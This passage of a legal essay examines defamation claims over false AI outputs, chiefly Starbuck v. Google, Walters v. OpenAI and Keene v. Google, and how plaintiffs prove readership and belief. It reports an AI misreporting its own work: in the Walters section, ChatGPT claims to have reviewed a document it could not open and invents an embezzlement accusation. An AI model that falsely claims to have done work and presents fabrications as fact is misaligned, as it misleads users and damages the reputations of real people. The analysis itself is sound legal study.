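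Judges have been more careful with websites, where a page can go unread for years. In *Al Amoudi v. Brisard* (2006), an English judge refused to presume that a substantial number of people had read an article just because anyone could open it. The plaintiff had to offer some evidence that they had read it.

A chatbot answer is even less like a newspaper article, because the software composes it for one user and may never compose it again. The equivalent of circulation is the number of people who asked something that could bring up the plaintiff and received an answer containing the accusation. That number could be zero if the plaintiff is a private person. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, but that total doesn't show how many people read a particular sentence about a mayor in Australia.

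How a claimant can show that someone else read the statement depends on the type of product. Grok's reply about Campact was public, so a court could treat it much like a newspaper article. Only the user reads a private chat, unless the user shares it. An AI Overview falls between the two. Many people may run the same search and get a similar summary, but in the Munich case the text had changed substantially within six days.

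### Starbuck's 22 statements and his readers

*Starbuck v. Google* is the most detailed American ruling so far on whether anyone read a false output. Starbuck bases his claim on 22 statements, which he dates to 12 days between August 14 and October 17, 2025. According to his complaint, Google's Gemma and Gemini models generated statements that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, that he had falsely claimed to have served in the military, that he had shot a man in the leg over a parking space, and that he had been at or near the Capitol riot. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

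Starbuck had been complaining to Google for well over a year by then. In December 2023 he found that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer, and he posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee wrote to him the same day, and he emailed her the details. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help and handed in her resignation. His lawyers sent Google letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. These warnings are relevant to what Google knew, but they don't show that anyone besides Starbuck and Google had seen the accusations.

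Starbuck isn't seeking damages for the Bard outputs, which serve only as background, so proof that someone read one in 2023 would not establish publication of anything on his list of 22. Press coverage has blurred this distinction. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) described the ruling as one that could make Google liable for what Bard produced, including the link to Spencer.

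Google argued that Starbuck had not alleged who received any of the statements or under what circumstances. He had named no recipient and left out most of the prompts. Google also accused him of misusing developer tools to induce hallucinations, which would make Starbuck himself the audience.

Starbuck offers three kinds of evidence that other people read the statements. He alleges that the statements reached his children and colleagues, without explaining how. He describes two people who approached him in 2025. He also relies on a Gemini output that gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received false information about him, a figure that may be fabricated.

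The two encounters are the most useful part, but both have gaps. In the first, a woman asked Starbuck whether it was true that "all those women" had accused him. Her mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes, and another member had pulled up a biography generated by Google's AI. That member certainly saw the text, but the woman who spoke to Starbuck may have read it herself or only heard about it.

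In the second encounter, a stranger believed that Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot and said he had read it on Google AI. The stranger might have confused Google with Meta, since Starbuck had accused Meta's chatbot of generating the same falsehood and the suit against Meta had been in the news. Starbuck also gives only the year of each encounter, so both could have happened before August 14, when the first of the 22 statements appeared.

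### Why the judge let the claim proceed

None of these gaps was enough to end the case. Under Delaware law, a claim can proceed if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", and the judge must draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favor. Adams therefore had to decide only whether someone could have read the statements, not whether anyone had.

Adams began with the figure of 2.8 million. Google objected that Starbuck claimed its AI habitually produced falsehoods, yet asked the court to believe this one output. Adams replied that Google was in effect asking her to infer that the AI's output was never true, which would be an inference in Google's favor. She wrote that the software might have tracked its users, counted them correctly, and produced the number without improper manipulation by Starbuck.

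If the figure of 2.8 million users was right, many people had received something false about Starbuck, although not necessarily one of the 22 statements. Either Starbuck or a third party had received each of those. Adams inferred that some of those users, and not only Starbuck, had received the statements.

That last inference is the weakest. Two million people could have received the claim about the Capitol riot while nobody but Starbuck saw the one about the nanny. The details also changed from one answer to the next. Starbuck describes one query that produced two invented accusers, "Caitlin Eskew" and "Stephanie Noel", and another that added a "Jessica Dove". On a motion to dismiss, the judge could draw the inference in Starbuck's favor, but at trial Starbuck will have to show which statements other people read.

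Adams accepted the woman and the stranger as recipients of whatever they had read, and she did not require their names. Delaware judges had previously allowed a claim that identified the recipients only as "members of the community". Google relied on a 2020 case, *Schweitzer v. LCR Capital Partners*, but Adams distinguished it because the plaintiff there had recited the elements of defamation without alleging any supporting facts.

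She also worried that Google's rule would force a plaintiff in a case of mass publication to describe how thousands or millions of people came to read a statement, and she cited the newspaper presumption on this point. The comparison helps Starbuck more than it should, because the parties dispute whether any mass publication took place, and Starbuck's circulation figures came from a chatbot rather than from sales records like a newspaper's.

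Adams wrote in a footnote that proving third parties received the statements "may prove challenging" for Starbuck later in the case. His lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the two people would have to be named and testify, and added that this was "probably our problem at that stage". Without their testimony, Starbuck would be offering his own account of what strangers told him they had read, and Google would object to it as hearsay.

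The ruling may have little influence outside Delaware. In *Can AI Libel You?*, a recorded discussion of the case, Volokh and Bambauer (2026) discussed the state's pleading rules, which they consider unusually permissive. Murray and Keene face the stricter federal test. Murray would probably meet it on publication, since he points to identifiable people. A plaintiff whose best evidence was a chatbot's estimate of its own audience would face a much greater risk of dismissal.

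### When the plaintiff does the asking

People usually discover a false output by looking themselves up, and then they keep asking. Starbuck's account contains signs of this, since some of the outputs came after a user had "pressed further", asked how many victims there were, or requested more detail about an article that did not exist. Those sound like questions from someone investigating the software. If Starbuck typed them, the answers went only to him.

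A plaintiff who was the only person to see a chatbot's false answers about him generally can't establish publication by sharing them. Under the commentary to section 577, a person who receives a defamatory statement about himself and knowingly passes it on has generally published it himself. This applies even if he posts a screenshot to warn people and reaches a larger audience than the chatbot did.

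Lawyers and friends are harder to classify, because they are literally third parties. In the classic English case, *Duke of Brunswick v. Harmer* (1849), the Duke sent a servant to buy a copy of a newspaper that had defamed him 17 years earlier, and the court held that selling it to the servant was a fresh publication. Modern English courts are less willing to hear such claims. In *Jameel v. Dow Jones* (2005), only five people in England had followed a link to the article, and three of them belonged to the plaintiff's camp. The Court of Appeal stopped the case as an abuse of process because the cost of a trial would be out of all proportion to what the plaintiff could gain.

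American law handles the problem mainly through consent. A plaintiff who arranges for a defendant to make a defamatory statement has normally consented to its publication, and section 583 of the Restatement makes consent a complete defense. Section 584 makes an exception for honest inquiries. If a man hears that his former employer is calling him a thief and asks a friend to find out, the employer can't escape liability for repeating the accusation to the friend just because the victim sent him.

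A friend who checks what a chatbot produes about the plaintiff could fit that exception if the plaintiff really wanted to find out what others were seeing. The argument weakens with each repeated query. By the fiftieth, a plaintiff's lawyer is collecting evidence, and a judge could reasonably conclude that the plaintiff has consented to the answers.

Even where a friend who runs a query because the plaintiff has told her the answer will be false counts as a reader, the claim may be worth very little. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, Volokh distinguished people who might have been deceived about Starbuck from people who already knew about the hallucinations and were investigating them, and he thought the first group could support liability. The friend is in the second group, and she is unlikely to think less of the plaintiff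 afterward.

Starbuck attributes some of the August 15 outputs to "queries submitted by a third party". Google will want to know who submitted them and whether Starbuck or his lawyers had asked for them. A stranger who submitted them out of curiosity would count as someone else who read the statements. If the third party was a paralegal working for his lawyers, Starbuck would have to argue about section 584.

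#### Leading prompts and developer tools

A leading prompt raises a separate issue, because a stranger who types one is still a reader. Suppose a neighbor has heard a rumor and asks a chatbot whether Starbuck faces accusations of sexual assault. The complaint quotes a nearly identical question. The question suggests a subject but leaves the answer open, so if the chatbot invents an accuser, the claim reaches someone who didn't already believe she existed. But a user who tells the software to write a scandalous story about Starbuck can hardly learn anything from the result.

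When the plaintiff wrote the leading prompt, the answer was not published to anyone else, so its main use is as evidence of what other users were getting. It is a fair sample only if other users were asking something similar.

Google's complaint about developer tools is relevant because tools like AI Studio, where Google offered Gemma, typically let the user change how the model behaves. A developer can write a standing instruction that the model follows throughout the conversation, or raise the "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. An answer produced after such changes may be weak evidence of what someone would see when looking up the same name on a phone. A screenshot of only the answer doesn't show whether the user changed the model's behavior this way, so a plaintiff should keep the whole conversation and record the product's name and settings.

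### The false terrorist alerts in TransUnion

The Supreme Court has considered a system that automatically made false accusations, though it was not a language model. TransUnion, a major American credit bureau, sold businesses an extra check that compared each customer's name with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people as potential matches.

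In February 2011, the dealer at a Nissan dealership in California ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez after he and his wife had agreed on a price for a car. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife had to buy it in her own name.

Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal statute that requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. Both sides agreed that during the seven months in question, TransUnion had sent possible creditors the reports of 1,853 class members, including Ramirez, but not those of the other 6,332. A jury awarded each class member more than $7,300, or over $60 million in total, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

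In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 class members whose credit reports had been sent to third parties could sue over the inaccurate files. Federal courts can hear a damages claim only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm. The majority found that these 1,853 people had suffered a harm similar to defamation, even though the reports called them only "potential matches" to names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It compared the false alerts in the other class members' files to an insulting letter that someone wrote and left in a desk drawer.

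The drawer comparison fits a language model well. A model may be disposed to produce a false accusation whenever someone asks about a certain person, and that person may well be distressed by this, but the accusation reaches no one until somebody asks. The majority accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of future harm can justify an injunction, but it would not treat that risk alone as grounds for damages.

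TransUnion's customers had paid for the reports, so there was at least a record of how many were sent. But proof that a report was sent may not be enough. Ramirez's side argued late in the case that TransUnion had "published" the alerts to its own employees and to the vendors that printed its letters. The majority answered that even the cases his side cited generally required evidence that somebody had "actually read and not merely processed" the document.

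*Fernandez*, the case Adams cited on newspapers, shows how strictly a court can apply this requirement. A tenant-screening company had sent a property manager a report that flagged an applicant as a possible match to the same government list. The appeals court held that the applicant lacked a concrete injury without evidence that someone at the property manager had read and understood the alert. A developer could make the same argument about an AI Overview that loaded on a user's screen but that the user scrolled past.

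The limit on who can sue in federal court doesn't bind state courts, where Starbuck and Wolf River have their cases. Those courts apply their own rules on publication, which vary by state. An Arizona legal guide, *7.2.3 Publication*, reports that communication between two agents of the same company counts as publication there, though it is usually privileged if made in good faith. Under such a rule, an employee reviewing chats for a developer could conceivably count as the reader, but that would be a poor basis for a lawsuit because her job is to look for mistakes.

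### Logs, screenshots and witnesses

The best proof of publication is a person who remembers reading the statement and still has a copy. Chatbots often save a user's conversations, so a client who looked up a contractor in March may be able to open the same answer in June, with the date and the prompt. Search summaries are harder to recover because they can disappear when the page closes. A browser history may show that someone searched for the contractor without preserving the summary.

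If no one who read the statement comes forward, the evidence is on the developer's servers. A chat log can show the prompt, the answer, the time and the account. Search logs can show how many people looked up the plaintiff's name and, if the developer keeps this information, which of them received a generated summary and what it contained. Neither can prove that a user read far enough to see the accusation, but a follow-up question about it would come close.

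Courts have had to decide how much of this material an AI company must keep and hand over. The most prominent example is the copyright litigation that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI normally erased those within 30 days, and it objected that the order overrode its privacy promises. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September, after the parties reached an agreement.

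Next, in November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI replied that more than 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the case and proposed searching for the relevant ones instead. Wang refused to change the order, and Stein affirmed it in January 2026. The judges considered that the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access to the material adequately protected users' privacy.

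These rulings help a defamation plaintiff by showing that judges will order a developer to produce millions of private chats. But a random sample would be almost useless to most plaintiffs. OpenAI had tens of billions of stored conversations, so a sample of 20 million contained at most about one in a thousand. If 300 people had asked about a local contractor, the sample would probably include none of their conversations. Removing identifying details from the chats might also delete the contractor's name.

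This plaintiff needs a search of all the logs for one name, which is closer to what OpenAI had proposed. Such a search would expose far fewer strangers' conversations, but those conversations would be more sensitive because the plaintiff would want to identify the users and question them. A judge might have the developer contact those users first, or let it disclose the text but withhold their identities until the plaintiff had shown a need for them. Developers may also invoke the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts when certain online services can disclose the contents of users' communications. It is unclear how far that law covers conversations with a chatbot.

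Promptly sending the company a letter that names the false statement, the product and the dates could matter more than any of these arguments, because a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If the company has already deleted the logs on its ordinary schedule, the plaintiff has little recourse. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company only if it meant to deprive the plaintiff of them.

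### Estimating the chance that anyone saw it

Without logs of the answers, a plaintiff might try to prove readership by arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert puts questions about the plaintiff to the model many times and finds the false accusation in 2 percent of the answers. If *p* is that share and *n* is the number of times other people asked, then:

P(at least one answer contained the accusation) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

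The expected number of such answers is *n* × *p*.

| Queries by other people (invented) | Chance of at least one false answer | Expected number of false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 35 | 51% | 0.7 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 6 |

On these numbers, 35 queries would just meet the usual civil standard of proof. With 300 queries, there would be six readers if each of the six expected answers went to a different person who read it.

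The calculation depends on several assumptions a developer would challenge. The count of queries must exclude those made by the plaintiff and the lawyers. The 2 percent rate must hold for the questions real users typed and the version of the model running at the time. The rate is also an estimate, and if it came from two false answers in 100 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 7 percent. For 20 queries, that range puts the chance that someone else read the statement between 5 and 77 percent.

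The formula's assumption that answers are independent matters even more. It is reasonable for separate chats, but a search engine might generate one summary, store it, and show it to everyone who runs the same search. If all 300 users see the same stored summary, and it has a 2 percent chance of containing the false accusation, the expected number who see the accusation is still six. But the chance that anyone saw it drops from 99.8 percent to 2 percent, because either all 300 users saw it or none did.

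*TransUnion* suggests that a court might not accept such a calculation. About 23 percent of the class had their reports sent out in seven months. At a steady rate, and treating each period as independent, about four in five would have had a report sent out within four years. Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action*, a commentary from a group that filed a brief supporting Ramirez, acknowledges that the majority recognized that more reports may well have gone out over the longer period. The majority still held that the plaintiffs had not carried their burden, because it considered the inferences too weak, and it pointed out that the lawyers could have tried to contact the class members.

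Courts have long been uneasy about verdicts based on probability alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman off the road in Massachusetts, and only one company had a license to run buses on that street. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to prove the bus belonged to the company, even if it probably did.

A plaintiff would cite *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), in which the Supreme Court let workers at a pork plant use average times from a sample to show how long they had spent putting on protective gear, because their employer had not recorded the time. The argument has some force against a developer that kept no logs, but Tyson had a legal duty to keep records of hours worked, and developers generally have no duty to record who read what.

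The calculation is more likely to succeed as support for other evidence. A judge could treat a 99.8 percent chance of finding something as a good reason to order a search of the logs. If one client testifies that she read the accusation, jurors could use the same figure to judge whether she is likely to be mistaken. If a developer has the logs and argues that the estimate is too high, the judge will probably ask for the actual number.

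## Whether readers take the statement as fact

A person who read a false output may have dismissed it at once. Lawyers tend to merge two questions: whether a reasonable reader, seeing the words where they appeared, would take them as a statement of fact, and whether a particular reader believed them. The answers can differ, since a gullible person may believe an obvious joke, and an accused man's sister may not believe a plain accusation of theft because she knows him.

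American plaintiffs must always show that a reasonable person could understand the statement as factual, because the First Amendment protects statements that nobody could reasonably understand that way. Judges disagree about whether plaintiffs must also show that someone who received the statement believed it. According to the Restatement's commentary, a statement is defamatory if it tends to harm a reputation, even if it did no harm in the particular case because the speaker had no credibility. On that view, a reader's disbelief reduces the damages but doesn't defeat the claim. Some Georgia judges, however, have rejected claims because nobody who received the statement believed it.

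| | This reader believed it | This reader did not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable reader would take it as fact | The claim can proceed | Georgia: the claim fails. Delaware: the claim can proceed, though damages may be small |
| A reasonable reader would not | The claim fails | The claim fails |

### ChatGPT's answers about Mark Walters

*Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia case that ended in judgment for the developer, belongs in the bottom right cell if the judge was right. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the most detailed account of the facts. It is one side's version, but it relies heavily on the chat logs and sworn testimony.

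On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand.com, sat on the foundation's board and had already read its press release about the suit. He wanted ChatGPT to summarize the complaint.

He first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. Then he opened a new chat, pasted only a link to the document, and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations against the defendant. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access. Within a second, it replied that it could not read or retrieve documents and suggested consulting a lawyer.

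Riehl entered the link again with no other text. This time ChatGPT apologized, claimed to have reviewed the document, and summarized a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it did not name. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link. ChatGPT answered yes and this time named the defendant as Mark Walters. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT produced one.

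Riehl had been friends with Walters for more than a decade and knew he had never handled the foundation's money. He also had the real complaint and looked at it during the chat. He searched the web for embezzlement accusations against Walters and found nothing. The case number in ChatGPT's answer belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked about news reports, ChatGPT gave its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, some 20 months before the foundation sued. Riehl then called the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, who told him none of it had happened. When Riehl challenged it again, ChatGPT still described the document as a genuine complaint against Walters. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl needed about an hour and a half to establish that the accusation was false. He never published it.

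OpenAI had warned Riehl repeatedly. Its terms of use mentioned incorrect output about real people, and he accepted them when he opened his account and again that day when he bought a subscription. Throughout the chat, a line below the text box read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl already had reason to doubt its answers, since he had previously received some that he called "flat-out fictional".

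### Why the judge ruled for OpenAI

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025, for several independent reasons, including Walters's failure to prove fault or recoverable damages. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), attributes her ruling on the output's meaning to both the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he did not believe what he read.

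Whether a reasonable reader would take a statement as fact is a different question from whether the actual reader believed it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Judge Cason's conclusion that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have thought the output communicated "actual facts". She relied on ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, its warnings and Riehl's past experience with invented answers. She then held that the output carried no defamatory meaning because Riehl himself had not believed it.

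The first of these holdings is open to doubt. OpenAI took the "actual facts" test from cases about fiction and performance. In one, the wrestler Hulk Hogan (Terry Bollea) sued over a tirade in a scripted wrestling storyline. In another, a former Miss Wyoming sued *Penthouse* over a story whose heroine could make men levitate. Sensible audiences knew that neither the tirade nor the story reported real events. ChatGPT's answer, by contrast, purported to report what a court document contained. Riehl doubted whether that report was accurate, which is different from doubting whether it was presented as fact.

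Walters made much the same point in his opposition, arguing that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool and that "research tools are not works of fiction", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. His lawyers wrote that, at the very least, a jury should decide. Volokh makes a similar distinction on The Volokh Conspiracy. He thinks a disclaimer that labels something as fiction or parody may well work, but developers instead advertise their output's general reliability and acknowledge a risk of error.

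Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". But people don't try to verify what they read as fiction, so Riehl's web search and his call to Gottlieb make sense only if the output made a claim that could have been true.

The holding on actual belief has better support in the evidence, though some of Riehl's testimony complicates it. He testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT was describing a different lawsuit against Walters, which it had found in nonpublic files. OpenAI argued in a footnote that no reasonable user would have read the answer that way after asking about one particular complaint. A passing suspicion isn't belief, and Riehl had given it up by the end of the day. Still, his testimony shows that an experienced user who knew the summary was wrong could wonder for a while whether the accusation was partly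 true.

### A reader who knows nothing about hallucinations

Suppose the same answers had gone to a conference organizer who was thinking of inviting Walters to speak. She had never used a chatbot or met him, and she had a link to the complaint but hadn't opened it. She would lack most of what made Riehl skeptical. She would have no earlier fictional answers to remember and no reason to know who the foundation's treasurer was. The knowledge cutoff would come up only if she asked about something recent.

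She would still see the general warning about inaccuracy below the text box and the initial reply that ChatGPT could not open links. That reply is OpenAI's best evidence because it concerned this specific task. But the next answer included an apology and a claim to have read the document. Someone used to ordinary websites could easily conclude that the first attempt had failed and the second had worked. She wouldn't learn otherwise from the warning, since a general risk of inaccuracy doesn't imply that software will summarize a document it has never opened.

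OpenAI's expert testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags", according to the ABA Journal. That was true for Riehl. The organizer would notice that the two answers contradicted each other, but probably wouldn't know which to trust.

The words "in Riehl's position" therefore matter a great deal. The more of a reader's private knowledge a judge attributes to the reasonable reader, the closer the objective test comes to a test of what the actual reader believed. If Riehl's friendship with Walters and his seat on the board count as part of his position, the two tests are nearly the same.

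English judges decide what the words would mean to a hypothetical ordinary reader. They normally consider a reader's private knowledge only when the claimant relies on it to show a hidden meaning. In a July 2026 article on the media law site Inforrm, the English lawyer Nataly Tedone suggests that Judge Cason's attention to a "reasonable user" of AI in Walters v. OpenAI could nevertheless influence English courts. She adds that the assumption behind it may become harder to defend as people come to rely on AI at work and at home. Walters would probably have lost in England too, because a claimant there must show serious harm to reputation, and the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it.

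### Starbuck: no proof of belief, and no disclaimer in the record

Google relied on Cason's ruling when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's suit. It argued that Starbuck had not alleged that a reasonable reader would be misled, or that any actual reader had believed the outputs.

Adams rejected the second argument because Delaware plaintiffs don't have to prove that a recipient believed the statement. The decision she cited, *Feldman v. Marks*, is about whether the recipient understood the statement to be defamatory, which is slightly different from whether the recipient believed it. The court held that a plaintiff need not show that the recipient actually understood it that way, only that a recipient would. Still, if a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the recipient understood the accusation, it would be strange to require proof that the recipient believed it.

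She added that the two people who approached Starbuck had asked him to confirm what they read, so they had not immediately dismissed it. That seems right, but asking whether a statement is true shows only that the person hasn't decided whether to believe it. Defamation cases often depend on people who are undecided.

Adams distinguished *Walters* on the reasonable reader because Cason had ruled after discovery, with Riehl's testimony and the chat logs, while Adams had only a complaint that didn't mention a disclaimer. Google asked Adams to take judicial notice of its warnings, which would have meant accepting them without evidence. She refused because she could not tell which warnings, if any, the people who read about Starbuck had seen.

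Google can therefore raise the disclaimers again once there is evidence about them. That evidence will have to be specific to each product, because the outputs about Starbuck came from more than one, and a warning in a tool for software developers does not show what a parent saw when she looked him up. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that either.

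### Keene: the disclaimer that may not have appeared

The September 2026 ruling in *Keene v. Google* deals more directly with ordinary readers. Keene is suing over AI Overviews that described him as a prisoner serving a life sentence. In a January reply brief, Google argued that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts, given their disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026).

Judge Thomas Durkin was unconvinced. His opinion, quoted at length in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), first addresses whether there was a disclaimer. Google maintained that every AI Overview comes with a notice that it "may include mistakes". Neither the complaint nor its exhibits showed such a notice, and Keene replied that his lawyers had seen none in test searches. Durkin treated this as a factual dispute and analyzed the claim as if no disclaimer existed.

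Both sides could be telling the truth if the notice appears only after a user expands the summary, because every overview would then include it but many people would not see it. Google's design records should show what it displayed on the dates in question. As of mid-October 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no response from Google to Keene's amended complaint in the court record.

Google also argued that users could easily check the statement. Each overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain it. Durkin found that none of Google's cases supported the idea that a link to correct information cures a defamatory statement. He also thought the links gave readers less reason to look further, because a factual claim with a citation looks like a summary of something verifiable. The Munich judges likewise refused to accept readers' ability to follow the links as an excuse for Google.

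Durkin considered *Walters* "wholly distinct". Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and had received many signs that it was unreliable, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact. Durkin quoted Google's own description of search as a way to connect people with "relevant and reliable information". Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work* also supports the distinction, describing AI Overviews as "a different experience" from using a chatbot and emphasizing the work the company put into quality. Google's reliance on a case about a chatbot is awkward when it promotes AI Overviews as more dependable than one.

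This distinction may not last, though. The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used couldn't open web pages. Current chatbots routinely search the web and cite what they find, and many people ask them the kind of question that the searchers in Keene's case asked. A chatbot's answer with a list of links underneath resembles Keene's overviews more than it resembles the summary Riehl received.

### The argument from disclaimers

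Developers who rely on warnings assume that users see them, that users who see them don't believe the output, and that a statement nobody believes can't hurt anyone's reputation. If all three assumptions held for every user, hardly any claim over a false output could succeed. According to Eric Goldman's blog, "this litigation genre is moot" if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to prevent liability.

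#### Do readers see the warning?

Riehl certainly saw the disclaimer, but he typed the prompts himself, and false outputs also reach people who didn't. Someone who receives a cropped screenshot sees the accusation without the disclaimer beneath it, and people could read Grok's reply about Campact without ever having opened a chatbot. Terms of use are even weaker evidence that readers were warned, because they are an agreement between the developer and the user, and neither the victim nor the victim's customers agreed to them.

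Readers may also overlook a notice that is on the screen. The line under ChatGPT's text box was the same whether the answer concerned a recipe or a crime, and people learn to ignore text that never changes. A developer that relies on a warning should have to show that the particular reader probably saw it, using a record of the screen layout and the reader's own testimony.

#### Do warned readers disbelieve?

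The second premise is the weakest. A warning that an answer may be wrong gives the reader a reason for doubt, but usually not enough reason to reject the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a homeowner thinks 1 in 100 contractors has faced a fraud suit, and that a chatbot mentions such a suit 90 percent of the time when there is one. Let *f* be how often she thinks it invents a suit against a contractor who has never faced one. If the chatbot describes a suit, the probability she should assign to it is:

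P(real suit | output) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + *f* × 0.99)

| Her estimate of *f* | Probability that the suit is real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 65% |
| 2% | 31% |

A warning works by raising her estimate of *f*. If it raises the estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent, she goes from nearly convinced that there was a fraud suit to thinking the chance is 31 percent. That is still much higher than the 1 percent she assumed before reading the answer, so she may well hire someone else, and that would be reasonable.

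Volokh made the legal version of this argument in 2023 in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*. Some commenters thought that AI output couldn't defame anyone because no reasonable reader considers it completely reliable. He replied that readers don't consider newspapers or gossip completely reliable either, yet both can be defamatory. He also quoted OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, which says that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who have received accurate answers on familiar subjects learn to trust the rest. In the table's terms, a good track record lowers the reader's estimate of *f*, so the same small-print disclaimer is less likely to make the reader doubt a statement.

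The best evidence of how far people trust these answers concerns search. A 2025 Pew Research Center study analyzed a month of browsing by 900 American adults who agreed to share it. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits and a link inside the summary on about 1 percent. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits.

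These figures support Durkin's prediction that many ordinary users would not open the Wikipedia article, but they don't establish that users believed what they read. Pew compared different searches instead of showing some people a summary and hiding it from others, and the searches that produce summaries may be ones that need less follow-up. Hardly any of the summaries can have contained a criminal accusation, which more people might try to confirm, especially if they knew the person accused.

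People expressed more caution when Pew surveyed them directly later in 2025. Of those who had seen AI summaries in search results, 53 percent had at least some trust in them, but only 6 percent had a lot. A plaintiff could cite the 53 percent, and Google could cite the 6 percent. But people rarely click on links, which suggests that their general skepticism doesn't lead to much checking.

There are fewer experiments on warnings, and none of those described here used accusations about real people. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer hard logic questions and estimate quantities from images. Participants gave an answer, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer with the advice, and others saw different interventions, such as highlighting of uncertain passages. The interventions reduced reliance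 on wrong advice, but they generally didn't make people better at telling which advice to follow.

The wording and placement of a statement seem to affect whether readers take it as fact. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect, too small to distinguish from chance.

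This helps developers somewhat, since it shows that a warning can change what people believe. But the hedge that worked was part of the answer itself and appeared only in some answers, while a permanent notice sits at the edge of the screen and appears with every answer. Nobody has shown whether such a notice would make a homeowner disbelieve a specific, fluent account of a fraud suit.

#### Does a doubted statement do no harm?

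Volokh, on The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the Restatement's rule that someone who repeats a libel is liable "even though he expressly states that he does not believe" it. He argues that if open disbelief is no defense, neither is a notice that a statement may be inaccurate. Walters's lawyers similarly argue that a gossip isn't excused by adding that she doesn't know whether the story is true.

The rule exists because rumors do damage even when people doubt them. An employer with 40 applicants might reject one who is rumored to be an embezzler without believing the rumor. She may not be doing anything wrong, since checking takes time and she has plenty of other good candidates.

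Developers can also point to precedent. OpenAI cited a federal appeals decision, *Information Control v. Genesis One* (1980), under which a court "must give weight to cautionary terms", along with later cases in which hedges or disclaimers helped defeat a claim. It argued that its warnings were prominent and covered exactly the type of error that occurred. This is a fair reply to the comparison with gossip, because most gossips give no such warning. The line under the text box mentioned people specifically and was visible the whole time.

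The precedents OpenAI cited support its defense less well than the warnings do. In *Genesis One*, the cautionary words presented a company's view of a lawsuit as its opinion. Other cited cases involved phrases such as "we believe" and "we do not know", which writers use to mark particular claims as uncertain or as opinion. ChatGPT's accusation against Walters contained no hedge and read like a summary of a legal filing. The warning was elsewhere on the page and applied equally to every answer.

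A warning can defeat a defamation claim when it addresses the particular falsehood, as it did in the English case *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995). A tabloid printed pictures of two soap opera actors' faces on other people's bodies in pornographic poses. The article beneath explained that the images came from a computer game that used the actors' faces without their knowledge. The House of Lords rejected the claim because an ordinary reader would read enough of the article to learn that the pictures were fake. A developer in England would cite the case, but a chatbot's disclaimer, unlike that article, gives readers no information about Walters.

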